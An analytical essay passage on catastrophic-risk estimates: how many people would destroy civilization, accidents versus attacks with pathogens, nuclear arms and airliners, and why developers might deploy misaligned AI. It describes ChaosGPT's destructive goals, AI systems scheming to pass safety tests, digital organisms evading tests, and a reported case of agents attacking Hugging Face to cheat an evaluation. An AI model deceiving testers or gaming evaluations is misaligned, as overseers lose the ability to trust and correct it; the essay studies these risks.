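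If one American in a million would destroy civilization on purpose, a random sample of 5,157 would have only about a 0.5% chance of including one of them. A survey of this size would therefore probably miss them even if everyone answered honestly. And if just one respondent in 1,000 chose the most extreme answer carelessly or as a joke, these false cases would outnumber real ones by 1,000 to one.

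Religious belief shows a similar gap between what people say and what they do. Torres cites a 2010 poll in which 41% of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Almost none of them use violence to try to hasten his return.

### From mass murder to the end of civilization

Wanting to kill many people is much more common than wanting to end civilization. Hitler, Stalin and Mao caused tens of millions of deaths, but each wanted to rule or remake the world and needed it to continue. A mass shooter may want to kill everyone in a building without wanting to kill everyone in the country. Someone willing to kill a million people would have to kill about 1,200 times as many to reach Bostrom's threshold of 15% of humanity.

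Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, wanted to bring down industrial society but did not seek human extinction. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting an apocalyptic war or wave of global violence, and causing extinction. Many dangerous people have only one of these as their ultimate goal. Achieving any of the four aims could devastate civilization in Bostrom's sense, so counting only people who want extinction would give too low a number.

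The figures below shrink quickly as the criteria get stricter. They come from different populations and methods, so one row is not always a subset of the row above.

| Group | Rough share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People in whom chaotic motives have some hold | Up to 40% of Americans | Surveys |
| Sociopaths and psychopaths | About 3% of people | Published estimate |
| People who would destroy a city if it were easy | More than one in a million | Bostrom's judgement |
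| People willing to help Aum start an apocalyptic war | One in 57 million worldwide in 1995 | Assumes 100 willing helpers |
| Members of groups that wanted everyone dead, themselves included | None known | Torres's review of groups |

The 3% in the second row comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who use it as an example of a sizable group that may want to release AI systems to cause harm. Worldwide, that would be about 240 million people. A lack of empathy might make someone more willing to hurt others, but most selfish people benefit from electricity, money and other people. Counting all 240 million as potential destroyers would exaggerate the danger by several orders of magnitude.

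The number of people falls most sharply between those who hold a destructive attitude and those willing to carry out an attack, and this step also has the least evidence. The Aum row covers only one group, so it leaves out anyone who would have acted alone.

### Can politics change the number?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people living under it. He warns against treating those who would destroy civilization as a fixed group. Bostrom's argument from human diversity, by contrast, might suggest that every society has a similar share of them.

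In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and the authorities later brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade. She comes to despise humankind and invites an alien civilization to invade the Earth. Ćirković expects totalitarian rule to produce both victims like her and fanatics who embrace its contempt for life.

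This matters for Bostrom's main remedy, much more intensive surveillance and policing. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which expanding surveillance slowly creates a totalitarian society, which radicalises more people and so makes civilization more vulnerable. He recommends resisting totalitarian movements and trying to deradicalise potential destroyers. He is fairly hopeful about deradicalising people who began as opponents of tyranny, since their opposition suggests they still have a moral sense to appeal to.

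He offers no data on how many people totalitarianism has radicalised in this way, and his main example is fictional. The novel also contains a counterexample, an American billionaire who turns against humanity because of his ecological beliefs. Aum formed in democratic Japan, and Kaczynski and the Columbine attackers were Americans. People can therefore become this destructive without totalitarianism, although it could still make them more common. Torres expects climate change and species loss to encourage both ecological terrorism and apocalyptic movements, because people often turn to beliefs about the end of the world when their societies are under extreme stress.

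Bostrom expected that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk only slightly. By the same reasoning, a political change that doubled the residual would raise the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only about 5% or 10%. Ćirković replies that even a partial reduction could delay disaster, and that there is probably a minimum number of actors below which no catastrophe would happen.

### ChaosGPT and AI succession

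A month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, an anonymous open-source project turned it into an autonomous agent called ChaosGPT. Hendrycks and colleagues report that its instructions were to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". It collected information about nuclear weapons and posted messages meant to influence people, but it couldn't carry out long-term plans and did no serious harm.

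ChaosGPT shows that somebody was willing to give an AI system these goals within weeks of being able to. It is weak evidence about whether they would have done the same with a system capable of achieving them, because the project may have been a joke, a warning or a bid for attention. But Bostrom includes people who just want to see what would happen, and someone with that motive might run the same experiment on a stronger system without thinking carefully about the difference.

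The forum post *The desire to end the world* suggests that some people have an unconscious wish for destruction, which could lead scientists to perform dangerous experiments. If so, destructive and reckless actors would be harder to tell apart. But the idea is very difficult to test, and ambition or curiosity usually explains the same experiments well enough.

Another group thinks that AI should, or inevitably will, replace humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss three prominent examples. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has described AIs as humanity's rightful heirs and called it "speciesist" to insist on human control. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued that humans will not remain the "crown of creation", and that this is fine because they are part of a grander movement toward complexity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that AIs "could displace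 us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

Sutton returned to the subject in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that humanity has no unified view of what should happen, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He concluded that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable, but that people can choose whether to regard the new beings as their offspring. That year Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, held a symposium in San Francisco on creating a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. *Wired* reported that about 100 guests came, but attending doesn't prove that they agreed with the idea.

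Most of these people probably do not belong to the apocalyptic residual. They think succession would continue what is valuable about civilization, and many seem to imagine it happening gradually or without violence. Believing that succession is inevitable is also different from being willing to cause it. Someone who wanted only destruction would be just as happy with an AI that killed everyone and then did nothing of value, but Faggella would consider that a failure.

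Anyone who would deploy an AI knowing that it would kill a large share of humanity is an exception and belongs to the residual, however noble they think the successor is. Advocates who expect AI to treat people well belong with the reckless if their enthusiasm makes them careless or overconfident. Hendrycks and colleagues blur these cases by discussing succession together with "accelerationism", the view that AI should develop as fast as possible. They call that sentiment "alarmingly common" among leading AI researchers and technology leaders, but they don't give a percentage. Many people who want faster AI also want humans to benefit from it.

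Even a few people in the exceptional category could matter disproportionately. Aum's members had to acquire scientific skills that they mostly lacked, whereas some advocates of succession already work on advanced AI. One person in a million might be a reasonable guess for the general public but much too low for AI researchers.

### A plausible range

If there were an easy way to end civilization in one act, perhaps between one person in a billion and one in a million would knowingly use it, or about 8 to 8,000 people worldwide. The lower end is hard to believe, because Aum alone probably had more than eight members who would have helped to start an apocalyptic war. The upper end comes from Bostrom's estimate that more than one person in a million would destroy a city. Fewer people should be willing to end civilization, but because he says "more than", the number could still be higher, especially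 if one counts extortionists and curious people who would each do part of the damage.

The difference between the two ends of the range matters if a weapon becomes widely available. If 100 million people could make it, the higher rate would mean about 100 of them were willing to use it, as in the earlier example, while the lower rate would mean only about a 10% chance that anyone was.

The least certain part of any estimate is how many people who wish to destroy civilization would act on it. No large and varied group of people has ever had an easy way to do so, so nobody knows how many would use one. The lack of attempts so far is only weak evidence, since a person who would press a button might never spend ten years trying to build it. Military officers with the physical ability to launch nuclear weapons come closest to a test, and none has started a nuclear war. But governments screen these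 officers, and there have been too few of them to reveal a very rare motive. If one person in a million had that motive, a group of 100,000 unscreened people would still have about a 90% chance of including no one who did.

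## Have accidents or attacks done more harm with earlier technologies?

Nobody has ever had an easy way to end civilization, but older technologies such as pathogens, nuclear energy and airliners can kill people by mistake or on purpose. With pathogens, known accidents have probably killed far more people than known attacks by individuals or groups. Nuclear technology has a long history of accidents and false alarms, while terrorists have never carried out a nuclear attack. In aviation, however, accidental crashes have become so rare that deliberate acts cause most of the deaths in some years.

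### Leaks and poisonings

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events in which research, weapons work or an attack exposed people or animals to a dangerous pathogen. Most were laboratory accidents, and only a few were deliberate.

One of the deadliest accidents happened in 1979 in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, at a military plant that was producing anthrax for missiles. Workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours while spores drifted over a ceramics factory and nearby homes. Staff had already complained about airborne spores and neglected maintenance. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum et al., 2026) gives the official death toll as 66 and the witnesses' estimate as about 105. The true number is unknown because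 the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only 13 years later.

Careless actors, in the sense used earlier, caused six laboratory workers to catch SARS in 2003 and 2004, after the main epidemic was over. In Singapore, a student caught it from West Nile virus samples contaminated with SARS. In Taipei, a scientist in a hurry to travel cleaned up a leaking waste bag without proper protection and later exposed other passengers on his flight to a conference. The other four worked at one institute in Beijing, which had used an unverified method to inactivate the virus. One of them infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. The authorities quarantined at least 747 people.

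The best-known attacks did less damage. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, making 751 people ill and putting 45 in hospital. Nobody died, and Manheim and Lewis note that the attackers aimed to incapacitate people briefly. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, infecting 22 people and killing five. Investigators concluded that the sender was a government biodefence researcher who had taken the anthrax from his own laboratory, but he died before standing trial. Aum Shinrikyo also tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but infected no one.

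### The influenza of 1977

In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in north-east China and then spread around the world. H1N1 had disappeared from humans 20 years earlier. *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Rozo and Gronvall, 2015) reports that one of the virus's surface proteins differed from samples from around 1950 in only four of its 566 amino acids. Influenza normally changes much faster than that, so the virus had probably spent most of the intervening years in a freezer.

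Researchers disagree about how the virus got out. Many blame a laboratory accident. The World Health Organization (WHO) ruled this out at the time, after Soviet and Chinese laboratories said they had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for years, but they had an obvious reason to deny an accident. Rozo and Gronvall think a vaccine trial is more likely. Chinese scientists isolated nearly identical viruses in three places almost simultaneously, which a single laboratory accident would not easily explain. Many samples also failed to grow at higher temperatures, as is typical of viruses weakened for live vaccines. And a prominent Chinese virologist, C. M. Chu, privately told a colleague that the virus came from trials that had exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1.

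Burke and Schleunes (2024) trace the release to a false alarm in *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic*. In early 1976, a swine H1N1 virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and the United States launched a national vaccination programme. Scientists elsewhere began developing their own H1N1 vaccines, but the swine flu pandemic never came. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* reports genetic evidence that the old human strain escaped about a year before it was detected in 1977, which fits this account.

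If so, the researchers had some warning. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* describes a WHO meeting in April 1976 at which experts had heard that several investigators were planning to develop live vaccines from the swine strain. They urged extreme caution because the virus might spread to people or animals. The warning was about a different strain from the one that escaped, but the same danger applied to both.

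The dispute matters more for laboratory policy than for comparing accidents with attacks, because nobody meant to start a pandemic whether the virus came from a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Only a deliberate release would make it an attack. Rozo and Gronvall cannot rule that out completely but consider it unlikely, partly because experts don't believe the Soviet weapons programme seriously investigated influenza.

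The death toll is more uncertain than the motive. In the United States, the virus killed fewer than five in every 100,000 people, slightly less than ordinary seasonal flu. At that rate, up to about 200,000 people would have died worldwide, though one published estimate is as high as 700,000. The pandemic was mild partly because most people over 26 had been exposed to the virus before and were immune.

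A similar mistake could have been worse. In 2004 and 2005 a supplier of test kits sent thousands of laboratories the H2N2 virus, which had killed about two million people in the 1957 pandemic and had not circulated since 1968. Nobody is known to have caught it from the kits, but by 2005 almost nobody under 37 had any immunity.

### The totals, with and without COVID-19

| Event | Kind | Deaths | Main uncertainty |
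|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 influenza | Probably an accident or a failed vaccine trial | Unknown, perhaps hundreds of thousands | Both the origin and the toll |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax, 1979 | Accident in a weapons programme | 66 officially, about 105 according to witnesses | Missing hospital records |
| SARS laboratory infections, 2003–04 | Accidents | 1 | How some of the workers caught it |
| Rajneeshee poisonings, 1984 | Attack | 0, with 751 ill | Little |
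| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Attack | 5, with 22 infected | The suspect never stood trial |

Even without the influenza pandemic, the accidents in the table killed between 67 and 106 people, and the attacks killed five. Other probable accidents would widen the gap. An epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease, killed about 300 people in Venezuela and Colombia in 1995. The virus was identical to one that a local laboratory used to make diagnostic tests, although later outbreaks of a very similar virus have made investigators less sure that it came from the laboratory.

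These counts are incomplete. Manheim and Lewis point out that laboratories have strong incentives to conceal accidents, and a search of the medical literature had found only three of their 71 events. Attacks can also stay hidden. Aum's attempts with anthrax were discovered only because the police investigated its later chemical attack. Manheim and Lewis are moderately confident that research accidents are the most common kind of event but doubt that they are the most worrying.

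The table leaves out COVID-19 because scientists still dispute its origin. WHO's advisory group considers natural spread from animals the best-supported explanation, according to Dhawan and colleagues, but it cannot exclude a laboratory accident because it has not received all the information it requested. Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) puts the pandemic's toll at about 27 million excess deaths by November 2023. That is almost 40 times the highest estimate for 1977, so if COVID-19 came from a laboratory, every other entry in the table would be negligible by comparison. Even a 10% chance of a laboratory origin would add 2.7 million expected deaths to the toll from accidents. Including COVID-19 would not raise the toll from attacks, because neither leading explanation involves a deliberate release.

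### Nuclear weapons and reactors

The worst reactor accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 30 people within a few months. A study by United Nations agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among those most exposed to radiation, and other projections for all of Europe are higher. No terrorist has killed anyone with a nuclear weapon, and Bostrom notes that no non-state actor is believed to have ever had one.

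Some of the most skilled physicists in the world were responsible for the Castle Bravo accident. The hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954 was predicted to yield 6 megatons but yielded 15, about 1,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The scientists had left lithium-7 out of their calculation, but it contributed more energy than the lithium-6 they were relying on. The blast destroyed much of the test equipment, and fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

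The physicists knew their estimate was uncertain and gave a range of 4 to 8 megatons. But the range evidently allowed only for errors in the reactions they had included, not for a reaction they had left out. Bostrom considers it lucky that this calculation went wrong and not the one about igniting the atmosphere.

False alarms have caused no deaths, but they may have come closest to causing a catastrophe. In November 1979, a training program made American warning systems show a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. A missile launch in response to either alarm would have been deliberate but based on a mistake.

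The absence of nuclear war doesn't show that the risk was small. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, humanity would still have had about a 46% chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without one.

The absence of nuclear terrorism is also hard to interpret, because terrorists have never had the materials for a bomb.

### Airliners

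Airliner crashes killed more than 2,000 people in 1972. In 2015, when airlines carried many times as many passengers, the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted 136 deaths in accidents.

The association left two disasters out of that count because it classed them as deliberate. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. In October a bomb destroyed a Russian airliner over Egypt and killed 224. Deliberate acts therefore caused 374 of the year's 510 deaths, or 73%. That was an unusual year. In 2023, for example, one accidental crash killed 72 people, and no attack brought down an airliner.

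The worst attack in aviation killed far more people than the worst accident. The hijackings of 11 September 2001 killed 2,977 people, not counting the hijackers, most of them on the ground. The deadliest accident, a collision between two jumbo jets on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583.

Airline accidents became rarer because investigators could usually find the cause, and manufacturers and airlines could then fix it. Attackers, unlike engineering faults, look for ways around a fix, and a defence against one attacker may help another. Airlines reinforced cockpit doors after 2001 to keep hijackers out, and in 2015 a reinforced door kept the Germanwings captain out while his co-pilot crashed the plane. The co-pilot and the probable sender of the anthrax letters were both trusted insiders whose jobs had given them access and training.

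### How far the comparison applies to AI

Far more people use these technologies with good intentions than with bad ones, so the totals are a poor measure of how dangerous each person is. Suppose that 100,000 people worked with dangerous pathogens and that their accidents killed 400 people over several decades. That would be 0.004 deaths per worker. The sender of the anthrax letters killed five people on his own, more than 1,000 times as many as the average worker in this example. The totals still show which group did more harm, but the balance could change if a different mix of people had access to a technology.

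The record of attacks also reflects how difficult they were to carry out. According to Manheim and Lewis, many terrorist groups have tried to develop biological weapons, but none has successfully used a pathogen suitable for warfare. The only person known to have done so outside a government programme had learned how to grow anthrax at work. If an AI system gave the same skills to a million people, past failures would be a poor guide to what those people could do. This is a good reason to think that deliberate destroyers could become more dangerous than they have been, whatever the number of past deaths.

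A long series of small accidents doesn't show how likely an extreme one is. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 laboratory leaks since 1901, and only 29 killed anyone. Yet the 1977 influenza may have killed thousands of times as many people as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. The difference came mostly from how the diseases spread, and had little to do with how careless anyone was. Anthrax hardly ever passes between people, so only those who breathed in the spores at Sverdlovsk died, whereas influenza kept spreading.

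This may also explain why aviation is different. A crashing plane does most of its damage in one place, and the hijackers of 2001 killed thousands only because they chose buildings full of people. Accidents can do as much harm as attacks when the danger keeps growing after the original mistake. The danger from a misaligned AI could keep growing, as it does with influenza, if the AI could copy itself or gain power. Without those abilities, the harm would be more contained, as in a plane crash.

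The comparison also depends on whether acts by governments count as attacks. The American bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, far more than all nuclear accidents. In occupied Manchuria, Japan's Unit 731 killed thousands of Chinese people in experiments with anthrax, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*. If such acts count, attacks have done far more harm than accidents in nuclear technology. The same is true in biology, unless the 1977 influenza or COVID-19 counts as an accident.

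Some cases are hard to classify as accidents or attacks, in part because it is not always clear what a government did. An anthrax epidemic in Rhodesia in the late 1970s infected thousands of people and killed at least 82. Manheim and Lewis think the pattern of cases strongly suggests that it was not natural, and they suspect the Rhodesian government. But *The Rhodesian Anthrax Epidemic* presents arguments for a natural cause, including that about 95% of the cases doctors saw were uncomplicated skin infections. At Sverdlovsk, the government was building weapons to kill large numbers of people, but it did not intend to kill the people who died there. If a state trained an AI system for cyberattacks and then lost control of it, the resulting harm would be just as hard to classify.

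None of these governments belonged to the apocalyptic residual, since they wanted to win wars or stay in power, and neither did most of the non-state attackers. Apart from Aum, hardly any of the recorded attackers wanted to destroy civilization. The record of accidents matches the reckless residual better, but not exactly, because some victims had followed the rules. For example, an Australian researcher caught dengue fever from a mosquito bite in the laboratory despite wearing the proper protective equipment.

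People can correct their mistakes only if they survive them. Vaccines that still contained live virus repeatedly caused outbreaks of Venezuelan equine encephalitis from the late 1930s to the early 1970s. Epidemics stopped for nearly 20 years after the vaccine makers switched to a weakened strain in 1973. Other laboratories have been slower to correct their mistakes. A researcher at the University of Chicago died of plague in 2009, and two years later someone in the same laboratory caught anthrax.

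If an accident or attack had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it or learn from it, so the lack of such an event in history is only weak evidence that one is unlikely. AI developers could still learn from smaller failures, as airlines did, but only if those failures happen first and later systems fail in similar ways.

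## Why would developers who want no harm deploy a dangerous AI?

A technology can be very hard to make safe and still cause few accidents, because people can avoid using it until someone solves the problem. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would not fly, and hardly anyone would die in a crash. Carlsmith raises this as an objection to his own case for worrying about AI, since it suggests that reckless AI developers might be rare.

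The same pressure applies to AI products. Nobody would want a house-cleaning robot that sometimes killed the cat, and Carlsmith expects self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time they are common. Failures are also expensive. He cites estimates that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Developers also have a personal stake in avoiding the worst failures. The makers of a virus that could kill everyone, for example, have an excellent reason to keep it in the laboratory, since they and their families would die too.

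This reasoning works for systems that fail early and visibly, but it is much weaker for a system that does good work for a long time before it does anything dangerous. If a new type of plane flew perfectly a thousand times and crashed on the next flight, test pilots would approve it, airlines would buy it and passengers would board it before the crash.

### What a developer weighs

Carlsmith asks what could lead a developer to deploy a system that is in fact misaligned and will seek power once deployed. He says it depends on what the developer believes about the system and what the developer expects to gain or lose.

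How accurately developers judge an AI's safety depends on how hard they have looked for problems, how good the available tests are, and how closely the tests resemble real use. Experience with earlier failures and sound reasoning also help. The AI may also be deceiving the people who test it.

Deploying an AI could bring a developer profit, power, prestige, cures for diseases and the excitement of discovery. A developer may also want to keep up with a competitor or stop someone else from deploying first. Some of these gains arrive even if the system is misaligned, because it could earn money for years before it caused trouble. The possible downsides are an unreliable product, lawsuits, damage to the developer's reputation, and harm to the developer and everyone else.

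A little algebra shows how beliefs and stakes combine. Let b be the chance of catastrophe as the developer sees it, G the gain if all goes well, and L the developer's loss in a catastrophe. Deploying looks worthwhile if

(1 − b) × G > b × L

which is the same as b < G / (G + L). A developer who counts a catastrophe as 99 times as bad as success is good would deploy at any estimate below 1%. If competition made success ten times as valuable, the limit would rise to about 9%. A developer can also keep the 1% limit and still go wrong, by estimating the risk at 0.5% when it is really 5%. Overconfident developers set b too low, careless ones never work it out, and gamblers proceed because G is large. Few people make such decisions with a formula, and Carlsmith calls his own version a toy model, but the same considerations can sway someone who never writes them down.

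L covers only what the developer personally stands to lose. Carlsmith compares this with climate change, where the people who emit carbon bear little of the damage. He grants that the comparison is imperfect, because an AI catastrophe could kill the developer, perhaps at once. But a developer who accepts a 1% chance of dying in an extinction also imposes an expected loss of 80 million lives on others. Fear of death also doesn't stop everyone, and Carlsmith notes that many people have risked their lives for power, glory, military victory or scientific discovery.

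Strong incentives do not guarantee recklessness. Pharmaceutical companies also gain much from being first, but they have not abandoned safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and the market set a minimum standard. Carlsmith's account therefore explains how a sane developer could deploy a misaligned system, but does not establish how many would.

### Useful systems that are still misaligned

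Carlsmith illustrates the attraction of such systems by imagining that scientists engineer chimpanzees much cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory, and give them food and entertainment in return for intellectual work. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, invent clean energy technology and plan election campaigns. They don't care about helping people, but they cooperate as long as cooperation earns the best rewards.

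If a pandemic broke out and the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine, people would face intense pressure to use them. A candidate who refused their advice might lose to one who accepted it. As more people relied on the chimpanzees, they would gain influence and face situations they had never faced in the laboratory, including some in which they could get more food by taking power. Their good work in the laboratory, though real, would not have shown what they would do in those situations.

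Developers have more control over an AI system than these scientists have over their chimpanzees, because training shapes what the system pursues. The analogy therefore shows why people might use misaligned AI systems, but not that AI systems will be misaligned. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect economic and strategic incentives to push more advanced systems into defence and sensitive government work, with wider powers to act. They argue that society will probably reach a state in which one malfunction could lead to a loss of control, though they do not quantify the risk.

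A misaligned system may pass its safety tests because its faults appear only in situations the tests didn't cover, or because it is scheming to reach deployment, where it would have more influence. Suppose that one candidate system in ten is deceptive in the second way, and that aligned systems always pass. If the test catches 99% of deceptive systems, a system that passes has only about a 0.1% chance of being deceptive. If deceptive systems can recognise the test and always pass, the chance is still 10%. A developer who wrongly believed the 99% figure would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 90, despite seemingly responsible testing.

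Very simple programs have defeated tests in a similar way. Carlsmith describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria with digital organisms that copy themselves and mutate. To stop them from evolving to replicate faster, Ofria measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stopped copying themselves there. When he randomised the test to make it harder to recognise, they evolved to speed up their replication only some of the time, so some of them passed.

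These organisms had no plan and no understanding of Ofria. Selection alone produced their behaviour, because he deleted those that failed his test and kept those that passed. More recent systems have tried to beat a test more actively. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how an evaluation scored them and to cheat it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* and a Czech news report. This is evidence that AI agents will try to cheat a test, but not that they were hiding a long-term goal. That remains an inference from what a more capable system would have reason to do.

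Carlsmith expects weaker systems to deceive people clumsily at first, so developers would know about the problem and could work on it. But a method that catches clumsy lies may not catch better ones, and training that penalises the lies testers detect could teach a system to tell only lies they miss.

### The unilateralist's curse

Carlsmith argues that having more developers brings more variation in caution, incentives and judgement. The unilateralist's curse describes what happens when developers differ only in their honest errors.

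Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg model a group of actors, each of whom could carry out the same act alone. The act has a true value, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Nobody knows this value, so each actor estimates it, and the estimates scatter around the truth in a bell curve. The standard deviation measures how widely they scatter, and about two-thirds of estimates fall within one standard deviation of the truth. An actor goes ahead if their estimate is above zero.

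Suppose the act is harmful by one standard deviation of the actors' errors. An actor approves it only if they err by more than that in the optimistic direction, which happens 16% of the time. Each actor therefore has an 84% chance of holding back. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten actors in a group hold back is 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 18%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 82%.

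| True harm, in standard deviations of error | One actor | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 82% | More than 99.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.3% | 13% |

Clear evidence of danger weakens the curse. If better research cut everyone's typical error to a third, a harm equal to one standard deviation of that error would equal three, and the chance that at least one of ten actors went ahead would fall from 82% to about 1%. A more obvious danger has the same effect. The aircraft objection makes the same point, since anyone can tell that a plane that keeps crashing is unsafe.

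A shared bias toward optimism would raise the risk. If profit, pride or weak tests made every actor one standard deviation too optimistic, a harm of three would look like a harm of two, and the risk from ten actors would rise from about 1% to 21%. A bias of two standard deviations would bring it back to 82%.

The model includes no selfish or careless actors, so its percentages cover only the risk that remains when every developer has good intentions. If nine equally well-informed developers have refused to deploy a similar system, the tenth should suspect that its own estimate is wrong. Deploying without considering this would be reckless, even if the original estimate was honest.

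### How far apart are AI researchers?

The standard deviation in the table could take any value, so the strength of the curse depends on how much real estimates vary. Surveys of AI researchers suggest that they vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses a 2023 survey in which the organisation AI Impacts asked 1,321 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

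AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In 2023, the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). With the answers to three versions of the question pooled, 51% of researchers in the newer survey gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

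Suppose ten developers held views drawn at random from that survey, and each was willing to build advanced AI if it thought the risk was below 10%. About half would be willing, and the chance that all ten refused would be roughly one in 800. If new evidence convinced 90% of researchers that the risk was at least 10%, the chance that at least one of the ten was willing would still be 65%. If it convinced 99%, that chance would fall to about 10%.

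This is a rough illustration, because the survey asked about all future AI, while a developer decides whether to deploy one system. Someone who sees a 10% risk from AI as a whole may think their own next model adds almost nothing to it. The sample may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in leading venues, and about 10% replied. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more or less likely to reply than others.

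The wording of the question also affects the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts frames the question about extinction, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that people underestimate how robust its methods are because of misunderstandings. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. That gap justifies some of the criticism, but even the lower figure is more than a third of respondents.

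Part of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the field's central ideas. If those experts are also the least worried, some low estimates may reflect ignorance of the arguments. But people who already fear AI have more reason to study its dangers, so worry could lead to familiarity as well as result from it. Self-selection can have a large effect on estimates. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% beforehand, about three times the researchers' average.

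AI Impacts thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at frontier developers, whose opinions matter most here. Some of these researchers have publicly estimated the risk at 10% or more. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher estimates: Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if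 governments don't regulate AI and companies don't slow down together.

People who speak up about extinction are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. Nanda and Irving were interviewed for a series by the non-profit Palisade Research, which acknowledges that it drew on its own contacts and overrepresented members of safety teams. But some chief executives have given similar numbers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated a 10–25% chance that something would go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

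If these leaders mean what they say, they are building AI despite knowing the danger. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI, explains this differently for each company. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he claims that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understand them but "are locked in a race to get there first". By his account, OpenAI is closer to being careless and Anthropic to taking a gamble. But he is one former employee with strong views, and his resignation and interview don't show how either company weighs a particular deployment.

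### Do optimists become builders?

The curse could be much stronger if the people who build AI are unusually optimistic to begin with. In the earlier example, only 16% of well-meaning people approve an act that is harmful by one standard deviation. If everyone who founded an advanced AI company approved of building the technology, every founder would come from that 16%, and the caution of the other 84% would make no difference. Carlsmith compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimates the prize's value.

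Entrepreneurs tend to be optimistic about their own prospects. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a survey of 2,994 new business owners in the United States. Of these, 81% put their chance of success at seven in ten or better, and a third thought they were certain to succeed. They were much less hopeful about other businesses like their own. The survey couldn't show whether optimism led them to start a business or starting one made them optimistic.

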